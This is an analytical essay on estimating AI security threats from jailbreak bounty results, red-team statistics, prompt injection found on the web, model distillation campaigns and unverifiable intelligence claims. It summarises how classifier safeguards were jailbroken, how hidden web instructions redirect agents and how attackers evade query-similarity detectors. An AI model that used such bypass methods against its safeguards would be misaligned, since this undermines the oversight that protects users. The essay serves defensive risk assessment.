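*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of four later systems at Anthropic. In the paper, a flaw is "high-risk" if it gets answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the normal detail. A universal jailbreak has to get answers to all eight.

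| System | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Universal jailbreaks | Time the finders reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 hours on average for the universal ones |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100 hours for the universal one |
| Two-stage version of that filter | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 33 hours on average for the high-risk ones |
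| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 30 hours for the high-risk one |

The system in the top row has the same design as the prototype that nobody fully defeated in the first test, but its settings refused far fewer harmless requests. The prototype's good result did not carry over to a version that customers could use. The zero for the two-stage system covers only the bounty programme. Cunningham and colleagues note in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

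The production version has the lowest rate of high-risk flaws per attempt, but testers found only one in 198,000 attempts, which is too few to show that it is the safest. If its true rate matched that of the system in the top row, testers would find at most one flaw in that many attempts about 12% of the time. If it matched that of the two-stage system, they would do so 48% of the time. Before testing the two-stage and production systems, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers practice questions with marking schemes, and raised the top reward to $35,000. Higher pay and better information should have made those systems easier to break, but the new questions may have been harder.

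An expert asked how long it takes to find a serious flaw in the production version could defensibly answer either 30 hours, which the successful tester reported, or 1,736 hours, the estimated total for all the testers. An attacker who hires one talented person may need closer to 30 hours, but a threat model that uses 30 hours as the typical time leaves out the testers who failed.

AISI's specialists have broken every system they tested, so their results focus on how long jailbreaks take. Davies (2025), who leads AISI's red team, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the time to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes a similar rise, from minutes to several hours, as a roughly 40-fold improvement. Davies also reports that jailbreaks took 5 hours for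 requests about biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests.

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that in 2026 the team got hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. The change from seven hours to six does not establish a trend, because the models and the subjects may differ. A 2025 prediction that specialists would still get through would have been right, but a prediction that it would still take minutes would have been wrong for the best-protected systems. Estimates of effort can become outdated quickly. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

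### What failure to break a system shows

Suppose 100 comparable attempts all fail. If each attempt has a chance p of success, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. This is 5% when p is 2.95%, so zero successes in 100 attempts give a 95% upper bound of about 3% on p. For more than about 20 attempts, dividing 3 by the number of attempts approximates this bound well.

| Failed attempts | 95% upper bound on the chance of success |
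|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

If the company hires five teams and all of them fail, it still can't rule out a 45% chance of success per team. If the chance were any higher, all five would fail less than 5% of the time. This doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the true chance is below 45%.

The attempts also have to be comparable with each other and with the attack the company fears. A thousand attempts by one person varying the same idea may provide little more evidence than a single attempt, so it is safer to count people than messages. In Anthropic's first test, 183 active participants found no universal jailbreak, which gives an upper bound of 1.6% on the success rate per person. In the public demonstration, one person in 339 found one, or 0.3%. If the true rate in the first test had also been 0.3%, 183 people would have found nothing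 58% of the time. The two results are therefore compatible, although the questions differed and the participants' skills may have too.

The bound applies only to people whose skill and effort are similar to the participants'. The 183 participants spent an average of 26 hours each, while the universal jailbreak in the second row of Anthropic's results took 100 hours. The test doesn't cover someone who works on the problem for a year, or a state with its own research programme. Adding more participants of the same kind would lower the bound for people like them but provide no evidence about stronger attackers.

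A red team's failure is more informative when the team is stronger than the attacker in question. If ten experienced professionals with full documentation can't copy the dummy file in six months, an OC2 attacker working alone for several weeks probably can't either. If an amateur fails, the company learns almost nothing about whether professionals would succeed.

### Estimating how many flaws remain

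When red teams find flaws, the company will want to know how many they missed. It can estimate this with capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later see what share of a new catch is marked. With two red teams working separately, the company can instead see what share of the flaws found by the second team had also been found by the first.

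Suppose team A finds 12 flaws, team B finds 10, and 4 appear on both lists. Team B has found 4 of team A's 12 flaws, or one third. If team B is equally likely to find any flaw, it has found about a third of all flaws. Its 10 flaws are then a third of the total, which must be about 30:

N = 12 × 10 / 4 = 30

Together the teams have found 12 + 10 − 4 = 18 different flaws, so about 12 remain. The estimate is rough because the numbers are small. If the teams had found 3 flaws in common, the estimated total would have been 40 instead of 30, and if they had found 5 in common, it would have been 24.

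The estimate is usually too low because red teams have read the same reports and use the same tools, and because some flaws are easier for everybody to find. Suppose the company has 60 flaws, but both teams' methods can find only the same 30. If the teams independently find 12 and 10 of those 30, they will have about 4 in common, and the formula will again give 30, omitting the 30 flaws that neither team could find.

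Attackers in contests seem to share habits. Dziemian and colleagues found one group of 63 nearly identical successful attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios, and a smaller group of similar attacks that came from nine different people. They suggest participants may have arrived at similar methods because they knew the same techniques.

The formula can also give too high a figure. If one team concentrates on software and the other on staff, they will find few of the same flaws simply because they divided the work. If they find none in common, the formula gives no answer.

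The company must also decide in advance when two findings count as the same flaw. The organisers of the prompt injection contest removed only exact duplicates, so the same attack with one word changed counted as a new success. Under that rule, two teams could exploit the same weakness and have no findings in common, which would make the estimated total number of flaws enormous. Grouping findings by the repair they need is more useful, because one repair would then remove the whole group.

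A company could reduce the problem of shared habits by hiring teams with different backgrounds, such as one of penetration testers and one of former intelligence officers. It should still treat 30 as a sign that many flaws remain after its 18 repairs, not as an exact count.

### Common criticisms of red teams

If a company gives a red team a vague goal, such as "see how far you can get", it can call almost any outcome a success or a failure afterwards. But a very exact goal can hide partial successes. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic's first test required a single universal jailbreak, because he thought one that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues had chosen the goal because they thought non-experts would need reliable help with the vast majority of steps to build a weapon. They also published how many questions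 each report had answered, which partly answers Willison's objection. In a test of whether a team can steal model weights, the company could likewise record whether the team reached the office network, the storage servers or the file itself.

Red teams are also criticised because testers don't resemble attackers, and Sharma and colleagues accept that their participants represent only some possible adversaries. To find out whether an attack is feasible, though, a company only needs testers who are at least as capable as the attackers and have similar resources. It can hire specialists, or give ordinary testers extra information to make up for their lack of time. This works less well for simulating attacks by states, because contractors can't supply a state's unpublished tools and long-standing informants.

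Secrecy is harder to deal with. The red-team leader in The Star's report demonstrated a jailbreak, but the New York Times agreed not to name the system for safety reasons, so readers can't compare the result with any claims the developer had made. Dziemian and colleagues gave each developer the attacks on its own models and gave the full data to the British and American institutes. They published only 95 attacks, all against one freely available model, because publishing everything would have helped criminals.

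Secrecy also lets a developer choose which results to release. If testers have a 50% chance of breaking a system in any one test, a developer that runs five tests has a 97% chance of getting at least one clean result to advertise. The developer could remove most of this doubt without publishing any attacks if an outside body held the predictions and the developer committed to publishing the number of tests, the hours and the success rates whatever the outcome.

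Easy targets can make attackers look more capable than they are. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025), in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, analyse a ten-day contest with 11 tasks and 217 active participants. About 98% solved the introductory task, but only about 34% solved the final one, which had several layers of defence. Similarly, in Anthropic's first test, more than 30 reports answered the easiest question at half the normal detail, but only four answered the hardest. An average over such tasks mostly reflects how many easy ones the organisers included. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that a malicious person would need answered.

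Organisers can also test real products instead of simulations. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-week bounty, with large prizes, for prompt injections against agent software in commercial use, and calls it the most realistic challenge of its kind so far. The model's developer co-sponsors the bounty, so that description is not independent. For weight theft, the nearest equivalent is to have a red team try to steal a dummy file stored where the real weights would be, behind the same controls and with the usual staff on duty.

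### Feasibility is not choice

A red team can show that an attack works, how often it works for people of a given skill and how long it takes, but not that a criminal would choose it. In the large contest of 2025, instructions hidden in outside material succeeded in 27.1% of cases, compared with 5.7% for instructions typed directly to the agent. This is good evidence about which attack is easier, but the participants didn't have to select victims, sell stolen goods or risk prison.

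Testers who choose their own route still don't show what real attackers would do, because they respond to the rewards on offer. When Anthropic paid for points on a marking scheme, many participants attacked the marking scheme. That was sensible for people who wanted the bounty, but a thief who wants the model's weights has different incentives. Only the record of real attacks shows what attackers do when they can choose freely.

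The company in the example can't use a red team to find out how many engineers would accept a real bribe, because the team can't lawfully recruit them to betray their employer. But the company can assume that a bribe has worked, give each team an engineer's normal account, and see whether the team can copy the dummy file. Suppose three of five teams succeed. If the experts think that one in twelve attempted bribes would succeed, the estimated chance that an attempted bribe leads to a theft is 0.6 × 1/12, or 5%.

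The company then requires a second person to approve any large transfer and hires five new teams, only one of which succeeds. The estimated chance of theft per attempt falls to 0.2 × 1/12, or 1.7%. With ten independent attempts a year, the chance of at least one theft by bribery drops from 40% to about 15%. Five teams are too few for precise figures, as the first round's three successes out of five are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. More teams would narrow that range but would not improve the guesses that one engineer in twelve would accept a bribe and that there would be ten attempts a year. They also could not show whether a gang that heard about the new approval rule would give up or switch to a software exploit.

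## Comparing predictions with recorded attacks

The company has to look at real cases to find out which attacks people choose when nobody gives them a target. It can compare its threat model with the public record and mark each predicted attack as seen in the wild, only demonstrated, or neither. It should then list the recorded attacks that its threat model left out.

### Grading predicted attacks

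MITRE, a non-profit American research organisation, publishes ATLAS, a catalogue modelled on ATT&CK that lists techniques for attacking AI systems. In September 2025 MITRE began to grade each technique by the evidence for its use. The table gives the three grades from MITRE's *Updates* (2025), with invented examples about model weights. The last row covers attacks that experts have only imagined, for which ATLAS has no grade.

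| Grade | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | It worked in a research or academic setting | Academics work out part of a small model's weights from its answers |
| Demonstrated | It worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic AI system | A hired team copies a dummy weights file |
| Realized | An attacker used it in a real incident | A gang copies a company's weights and sells them |
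| None | Expert opinion only | Several experts think a state could do it |

The grades don't show how often an attack happens, because one incident is enough for the top grade. They also apply to single techniques, while stealing a model's weights usually takes several. A technique that criminals have used against a chatbot may never have helped anyone reach a server where weights are stored.

The company also has to check who carried out each recorded attack. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) compares four case studies from ATLAS, and security researchers were behind three of them. One group found source code and passwords that Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, had left exposed on a server. Another fooled an e-mail filter, and a third tested its own employer's malware detector. The fourth case involved criminals, who in 2018 fooled a Chinese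 facial recognition system with altered photographs and issued fake tax invoices.

The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) criticises ATLAS for relying on documented attacks instead of anticipating new ones. Cisco was promoting its own framework, and ATLAS does include techniques that have worked only in research. But the criticism matters for anyone using ATLAS to test whether attacks were predicted, because a catalogue that grows after each incident will always seem to have covered it. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that one phase of a project with companies added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, and that MITRE now updates the catalogue every month.

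A fair test therefore needs a version of the list from before the attack. For example, MITRE added poisoning an AI agent's memory to its list in September 2025. According to *MITRE ATLAS*, an unsigned web page about the catalogue, Microsoft confirmed in February 2026 that attackers were using this technique. If that is right, MITRE added the entry about five months before the confirmation, though attackers may have started earlier.

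Long or vague lists of predictions also look more accurate than they are. An entry such as "supply-chain attack" will match almost any incident that involves a supplier. The company should decide in advance how closely an incident has to match, and should count the predictions that have not come true as well as those that have. A list of 100 predicted attacks that includes four of the five recorded ones may be less useful for setting priorities than a list of ten that includes three of them.

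### How much access researchers assume

Much of what experts know about attacks on AI comes from academic papers, which make assumptions about what the attacker can see and change. Grosse and colleagues compared these assumptions with answers from their 271 practitioners for six types of attack: poisoning, backdoors, evasion (inputs that a model misreads), model stealing (copying a model from its outputs), and two ways of learning about the training data. Each type was possible against some of the practitioners' systems, but researchers often assumed more access than outsiders had.

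Assumptions about what access an attacker needs can greatly change how feasible evasion attacks appear. About 34.6% of the practitioners gave outsiders enough access for an evasion attack that uses only the model's inputs and outputs. The share falls to 4.1% if the attacker also needs to see inside the model, as many papers assume.

Model stealing depends on how many queries an outsider can send. The table compares how many queries the attacks in 40 papers needed with how many the practitioners allowed. Another 19.1% of practitioners did not answer.

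| Queries | Papers that need this many | Practitioners who allow this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 5 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 9 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 16 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 10 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | – | 15.6% |

The attacks in most of the papers (25 of 40) needed between 100 and 100,000 queries, but only 12.2% of practitioners set a limit in that range. These figures overstate the mismatch, because an attack that needs 5,000 queries also works on a system with no limit. Adding up the rows shows that an attack that needs more than 100,000 queries could be possible against up to 16.7% of the systems, and one that needs very few against up to 44.4%.

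The survey measured only the access that practitioners knowingly gave. Someone with a stolen password may be able to inspect the internals of a model that its owner considers closed, and Grosse and colleagues accept that they may have underestimated the real threat. About a third of their respondents worked at companies with fewer than 50 employees, so the results may not apply to companies that train the largest models.

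Grosse and colleagues found no significant link between practitioners' knowledge of AI security and how accessible their data or models were. They suggest that the business model or the type of application may matter more. An expert estimating how exposed a company is should therefore find out what it sells before assuming that a skilled security team has restricted access to its systems.

### The system around the model

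Eykholt and colleagues object that published attacks also test the model without the system around it. A real system has logins, logs and staff who can block an account, while the model in a typical paper answers every query and never raises an alarm.

The main example is a published attack on a hospital model that flags staff who open patients' files without a good reason. A doctor or nurse tries to hide one such request among harmless-looking cover requests. The attack assumes that the attacker can examine the model and knows much of the hospital's access log. When the attacker knew the whole log, the model missed the forbidden request 77% of the time and the cover requests 100% of the time. When the attacker knew only part of the log, it missed the forbidden request 70% of the time and the cover requests 25% of the time.

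Even partial knowledge was a lot to assume, because an attacker would have to know of roughly 24,700 requests in an average week. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would see about 140 in that time. The comparison is rough, because one patient can generate several requests and staff also notice what their colleagues do, but the gap is still very large. Someone in the IT department might know enough, but Eykholt and colleagues point out that this person could bypass the detector altogether.

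Two standard evasion attacks each succeeded in all 100 trials against an image classifier trained to resist such attacks. The researchers then added a detector that compared each new query with the last 50 and raised an alarm if it was too similar. With the detector, the attack that used the model's internals succeeded in 7 trials, and the one that used only its answers succeeded in 13.

An attacker could evade this protection almost every time by sending enough harmless queries between the suspicious ones, but had to pay for them and guess how far back the detector checked. Eykholt and colleagues also noted that attackers could spread their queries over many accounts. Attackers who copied commercial models later used both methods.

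Real attackers may not need the published methods. Eykholt and colleagues cite a study of fake login pages that attackers used to try to get past a commercial detector. Few of the pages contained inputs designed to mislead the model, and those that did used blurring, cropping and misspelling rather than published attacks. Experts who know the literature well would have correctly expected people to try to fool such detectors, but they would have expected the wrong methods.

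Researchers who study the worst case can reasonably reply that giving the attacker every advantage helps them find weaknesses before anyone exploits them, and that a defence that survives doesn't depend on the attacker lacking resources or knowledge. Even *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026), which argues that the field produces too many attacks and too few defences, accepts that attacks help to diagnose weaknesses. Attackers can also unexpectedly gain the kind of access that critics call unrealistic. For example, Clearview AI's exposed passwords could have let an attacker download information about its models.

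The disagreement is mostly about how to use the results. Worst-case attacks are useful for listing what could happen, but the number of papers on an attack is weak evidence of how many criminals use it. The company should put the attack on its list and separately ask how someone would get the access it requires. If they could get it with a leaked password, protecting passwords may be cheaper than making the model harder to fool.

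### Human attacks from 2025 and 2026

The table compares part of the company's threat model with the public record. "Earlier lists" means the academic literature and RAND's 2024 list of ways to steal weights.

| Predicted attack | Public record | On earlier lists? |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a model's abilities through its interface | Seen | Yes, but on a much smaller scale |
| Using a stolen key or account | Seen | Yes, mostly as a step towards the weights |
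| Getting in through a supplier | Seen, against a user of AI | Yes |
| Hiding instructions in material a model reads | Seen | Yes |
| Theft of secrets by an insider | Seen | Yes, but the theft came before RAND's list |
| Copying the weights with a bribed engineer's help | No known case | Yes |

The best-documented attacks copied models through their ordinary interfaces. They used distillation, which means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies often distill their own models, but most forbid competitors to do so. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026) attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million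 to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

The accounts averaged only about 670 exchanges each, which a busy ordinary customer might also reach. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed its copying with unrelated requests, so a limit on each account would have done little to stop it.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation, and TechInformed reported that none of the three developers had responded publicly. But Anthropic described its evidence, and The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude* (2026) reports that unnamed industry partners had seen similar activity on their own platforms. Earlier the same month, OpenAI had sent a memo to a committee of the US Congress accusing DeepSeek of copying.

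In September 2026 the US government supported the accusation and extended it to Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. According to *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, the copying began no later than the end of 2024, and the Chinese government probably knew about it. The advisory is not fully independent evidence if the agencies relied on the AI companies' own logs. It also lists GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, although R1 came out early that year. The list must either cover later versions of DeepSeek's models or contain a mistake.

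Experts had foreseen this kind of attack but not its size. Model stealing is one of the six attacks that Grosse and colleagues studied, but three-quarters of the papers they counted needed at most 100,000 queries. MiniMax allegedly made more than 100 times that number. The papers mostly concerned simpler models, so the numbers are not directly comparable. Still, the largest query budgets in the literature were too small for attacks on a leading AI company, even though they had looked excessive beside ordinary companies' limits in 2023. Practitioners' worries were a better guide here than researchers' priorities. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) notes that most research on attacks concerned evasion, while practitioners worried more about poisoning and model theft.

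Criminals have also stolen access to models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how suspected members of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, stole a victim's AI keys from the victim's software suppliers. These keys let software use a model at the key holder's expense. The thieves then used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

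RAND's list includes stolen credentials and compromised suppliers, but as ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights. These thieves wanted to use the model under somebody else's name. The same group also broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. An AI company that shares a supplier with other firms could lose data in the same way, though the attacker would need to take further steps to reach the weights.

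Prompt injection now appears on the open web, not only in contests. Khodayari and Acharya (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 15,300 instructions to AI systems on 11,700 pages, or about one page in 100,000. Around 70% of the instructions were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display. Anthropic also lists prompt injection of AI tools among the methods opportunistic criminals use.

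RAND's 2024 list already included crafted prompts, so the technique was no surprise. But the web study counts instructions rather than successful attacks, and not everyone who writes them is a criminal. Some site owners may just want to stop AI systems from using their pages. Most of the 15,300 instructions also follow a few templates, so they may reflect far fewer independent decisions to try the technique.

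In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the company's AI technology. He had copied the files in 2022 and 2023, before RAND published its list, so the case confirms that insiders belong on the list but doesn't test whether anyone could have predicted the theft. He took documents rather than model weights, and the case can't be used to estimate how often a bribe would work.

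The company would learn most from attacks missing from its own threat model. A threat model that covered only theft of the weights would have missed the copying campaigns, in which the attackers never needed the weights. RAND did not intend its list to cover such campaigns, so their absence is not a failed prediction, but a company that treated the list as complete would not have expected them.

A broad entry for model stealing would not have helped much with the details either. The American agencies describe a grey market of resellers, premium subscriptions shared by whole teams, and software that switches to another provider when one blocks it. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), an aggregator's summary of news coverage, adds that some developers bought users' transcripts from resellers. Some experts may still have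 thought of these methods, and ruling that out would require searching every earlier list. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) aims to do part of this work by searching incident records, research papers and software repositories for threats missing from ATLAS.

### Correcting for attacks that nobody noticed

The number of recorded attacks depends on how often attacks happen and on how often they become known. If the company knew what share of attacks reach the record, it could estimate the true number:

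attacks ≈ recorded cases / detection rate

Suppose an invented record covers the same year and the same companies for two kinds of attack.

| Attack | Recorded cases | Assumed detection rate | Estimated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 40 | 80% | 50 |
| Insider theft | 5 | 5% | 100 |

Prompt injection looks eight times as common in the record, but after correction insider theft is twice as common. This ranking depends on an expert's guess that 5% of insider thefts become known. If 10% became known, the two attacks would be equally common. If 20% did, there would have been 25 thefts, and prompt injection would be twice as common. Two experts who accept the same record could therefore disagree about which attack happens more often.

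Breaking the detection rate into steps makes the guess easier to examine but not necessarily more accurate. A theft enters the record only if the victim notices it, the victim makes it public, and somebody adds it to the database. If the chances of these steps are 40%, 25% and 50%, the detection rate is 5%. If each chance is 1.5 times as high, the rate is about 17% and the estimate falls from 100 thefts to about 30.

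Small counts add more uncertainty. Even if the detection rate were exactly 5%, five recorded thefts would be compatible with anything from roughly 30 to 230 actual ones. By the same reasoning as for failed red-team attempts, zero recorded thefts would be compatible with up to 58. These figures assume that each theft has the same, independent chance of becoming known. In practice, one careful group might commit many thefts and avoid detection every time.

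Detection rates differ so much because some attacks leave far more traces than others. An insider who copies a file may leave a single entry in an unread log. Someone who copies a model through its interface has to send every query to the victim's servers, which can log it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying*, Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still under way, and saw nearly half of the traffic move to a new Claude model within a day of its release.

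Records of attacks also depend on what the people reporting them can see. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* draws on the AI Incident Database, to which journalists, users and researchers submit cases. They can see when a chatbot gives a harmful answer, but few can see what happens on a company's storage servers. Only 320 of the 1,130 incidents in the database by the end of 2024 could be linked to the AI vendors in the study. The database also covers harms such as discrimination, so 320 is not a count of attacks.

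Companies that publish cases choose which to include. Anthropic says the cases in its September 2026 report are the most notable and novel, not typical misuse. Such a report is good evidence that an attack happens but poor evidence of how common it is, because an unremarkable attack that happens every day may never appear in it.

Better detection can also make attacks seem more frequent. ClawBeat's summary attributes 151 million exchanges to a single operation linked to Alibaba, about nine times the total Anthropic reported in February for three developers. Copying may have increased, but Anthropic had also built new tools to detect it by February. The two figures alone aren't enough to tell how much each contributed to the difference.

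The record can also include false alarms. If a quarter of the 40 prompt injections in the example turned out to be harmless messages to web crawlers, the estimate would fall from 50 attacks to 30 / 0.8, or about 38. Correcting only for missed attacks would therefore overestimate how common a kind of attack is when people often report it by mistake.

The company can measure one part of the detection rate by having a red team copy a dummy file 20 times without warning the security staff, then counting how often the staff notice. If they notice four times, the company can estimate that its own staff notice roughly 20% of thefts. The test doesn't show how often other companies notice thefts or make them public.

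For the rest it has to ask experts, and it should do so before they see the counts, so that nobody can pick a rate to produce the ranking they expect. It can then report the rate at which the ranking changes instead of a single corrected number. In the example, insider theft is the more common attack if fewer than 10% of thefts become known. An expert who can't choose between 3% and 7% can still say that the true figure is probably below 10%, which is precise enough to rank the attacks.

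## Handling claims that cannot be checked

Some warnings are about attacks that leave no public record and that no red team can imitate. Suppose three advisers each tell the company that a foreign intelligence service is recruiting engineers at AI firms of the company's size, and none will say how they know. The company can't verify this, but it can find out where the warning came from and whether its decision depends on the warning.

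### Four obstacles

The claims in *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) are hard to check for four reasons. Harris and Harris are brothers who work at Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI and security. Over 12 months they interviewed more than 100 specialists, most of whom they don't name, and toured a data centre with former special forces operators. They were worried about espionage and sabotage against "superintelligence", a possible future AI far more capable than people at every task. The public version of their report leaves out many details.

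| Obstacle | Claim | What someone could still check |
|---|---|---|
| Secret evidence | Some states may be able to copy weights by picking up signals that leak from hardware | Whether the signals could carry that much data, and whether an outsider with a security clearance finds the evidence convincing |
| Anonymous source | A former OpenAI researcher knew of two flaws that together would have let someone take the weights | Whether he was in a position to know, and whether OpenAI's internal messages mention the flaws |
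| Event too rare to observe | An attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could shut a $2 billion data centre for over six months | The delivery time for the damaged part, and records of failed attacks |
| Attacker who doesn't yet exist | If an American lab gets close to superintelligence, China may steal its work, sabotage it and finish first | Whether each step is possible today, and which signs would appear first |

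Physical limits apply even to secret methods. A thief who recovered 1,000 bits a second from leaking signals would need about 250 years to copy one terabyte. At a million bits a second, it would take about three months. An official could say which rate is closer to the real one without revealing the method. Harris and Harris watched a demonstration in which attackers worked out the architecture of a small model only from its hardware's power use. This shows that hardware leaks information, but describing an architecture takes far less data than the weights of a large model, which fill terabytes.

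Anonymous sources often make other claims that somebody can check. Lab insiders told Harris and Harris in February 2025 that AI wrote up to 50% of their lab's code, and they expected 75% by the end of the year. Anyone with access to the lab's figures can score that forecast, much as organisers score experts on seed questions. A good score would suggest that the insiders know their own lab well, but not that they know much about Chinese intelligence.

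The data-centre claim combines a former special forces operator's estimate of the attack's cost with the site security lead's estimate of the repair time. The company could check the repair estimate by asking a supplier how long a replacement part takes. Perrigo's TIME article, *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, adds that the brothers had heard of a real attack on a component of a similar site, which failed. This account is second-hand, but the victim may have kept records.

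Adding detail to a story about attackers who don't yet exist can make it more convincing while making it less likely. The scenario in the last row has four steps: the lab gets close, China steals its work, China sabotages the lab, and Chinese companies finish the job. If each step has a 70% chance given the earlier ones, the whole sequence has a 24% chance.

### Three reports from one briefing

Suppose that before the three warnings the company saw a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that the foreign service was recruiting at such firms. It thinks an adviser is three times as likely to give this warning if it is true as if it is false, so each independent warning triples the odds.

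| Independent origins | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| Two | 9 to 9 | 50% |
| Three | 27 to 9 | 75% |

If all three advisers heard the claim at the same government briefing, the second and third advisers add no new evidence, and the answer is 25% instead of 75%.

The company may not know whether three people who give the same warning are repeating one briefing. Suppose it starts with a 10% chance that the warning is true and a 50% chance that the briefing is shared, and that any one source would give the warning 60% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false. After three matching warnings, the chance that the warning is true is about 30%. It would be 25% if the company knew the briefing was shared and 75% if it knew the sources were independent. The result is closer to 25% because people who repeat one briefing always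 agree, while independent sources often don't, so the agreement itself raises the chance of a shared briefing from 50% to 89%.

Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American intelligence agencies relied too heavily on one source, an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball, who claimed that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*, the Pentagon's intelligence agency circulated "almost 100 reports" from him in less than two years. An analyst who was 10% confident in the claim, treated ten of those reports as independent, and let each triple the odds would have ended up 99.98% confident.

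*The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007) describes how the United States came to rely on a defector's false claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. German intelligence controlled the defector, and the CIA worked from translations of German texts without speaking to him. The only American who had met him had doubts. Secretary of State Colin Powell nevertheless told the UN Security Council that other sources had corroborated the account. Those sources were repeating hearsay.

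To find out whether reports share a source, the company should ask each adviser who first saw or heard what they are reporting and how the information reached them. An adviser who can't name a source can often say whether they saw the evidence themselves, heard about it from one person or attended a briefing, and in which month. The company can then trace each report to its origin and count the separate origins. Identical phrases or mistakes in two reports suggest that they share a source.

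Shared phrasing is easy to find in this field. *Joseph Lin Testimony* (Lin, 2026) quotes the FBI director as saying in January 2024 that China has a bigger hacking programme than every other major nation combined. Harris and Harris use almost the same words and link to a newspaper article. Both claims probably go back to the FBI, so they count as one source.

A linked source may also have got its information from the person citing it. Harris and Harris describe what lab insiders told them about poor security and link to an article in The Washington Times (2024), whose information came from Gladstone. They present the statements as their own earlier findings, so they aren't claiming outside support, but a reader who only counts links could mistake the article for independent confirmation. One story in the article passed from a lab's security official to an AI worker, then to an insider, then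 to Edouard Harris, and then to the newspaper.

### How much weight testimony deserves

The main argument for using secret or anonymous testimony, as RAND did for a few state techniques, is that public data understate the most capable attackers. A company that accepted only public evidence would prepare mainly for attackers who get caught. Harris and Harris argue that states have more advanced methods than companies can know about, and that only intelligence agencies can estimate the threat.

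Testimony also helps a company find attacks it has overlooked. Harris and Harris knew of no widely used assessment that included the cheap attack on a data centre, and one operator said that simple add-ons would block the cheapest versions. A single witness is enough to put an attack on the company's list, because its own engineers can then examine the weakness, but estimating how often the attack will happen takes much more evidence.

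People who make claims that cannot be checked rarely learn whether their predictions were right, and they choose what to disclose. An official may describe the one operation that supports a policy and leave out ten that don't, and secrecy prevents anyone else from finding those ten. Vivid accounts can also seem like stronger evidence than they are. Harris and Harris twice print one operator's description of wrecking a component, which makes it more memorable but adds no evidence.

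The report's most serious claim is that China has "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American AI labs. The summary gives no source for this, and the main text attributes it to one former defence official. He added that legislators would push for tighter controls if they understood the problem. Earlier in the report, a former executive of the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office, makes a very similar remark. They could be the same person, in which case both remarks come from a single source.

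The rules for American intelligence agencies define "almost certainly" as a probability of 95% to 99% (ODNI, *Analytic Standards*, 2015). Testimony has to multiply the odds by 171 to move someone from 10% to 95%, or by 19 to move them from 50% to 95%. Harris and Harris could defend a high starting point, since a jury has convicted a former Google engineer of stealing AI secrets. But they don't define "penetrated", which could mean anything from one talkative employee to full access to the weights.

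Gladstone and some of its interviewees could also benefit from these claims. Gladstone earns money by advising the government on these threats. The State Department commissioned its 2024 report for $250,000, according to *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (Krietzberg, 2024). David Bader, an academic interviewed for that article, saw "a lot of hype" in the report but also many real threats. Gladstone's 2025 report recommends that data-centre builders hire people with experience of state attack operations, which several of its interviewees have. These interests don't make the claims false, and the labs have an interest in appearing secure.

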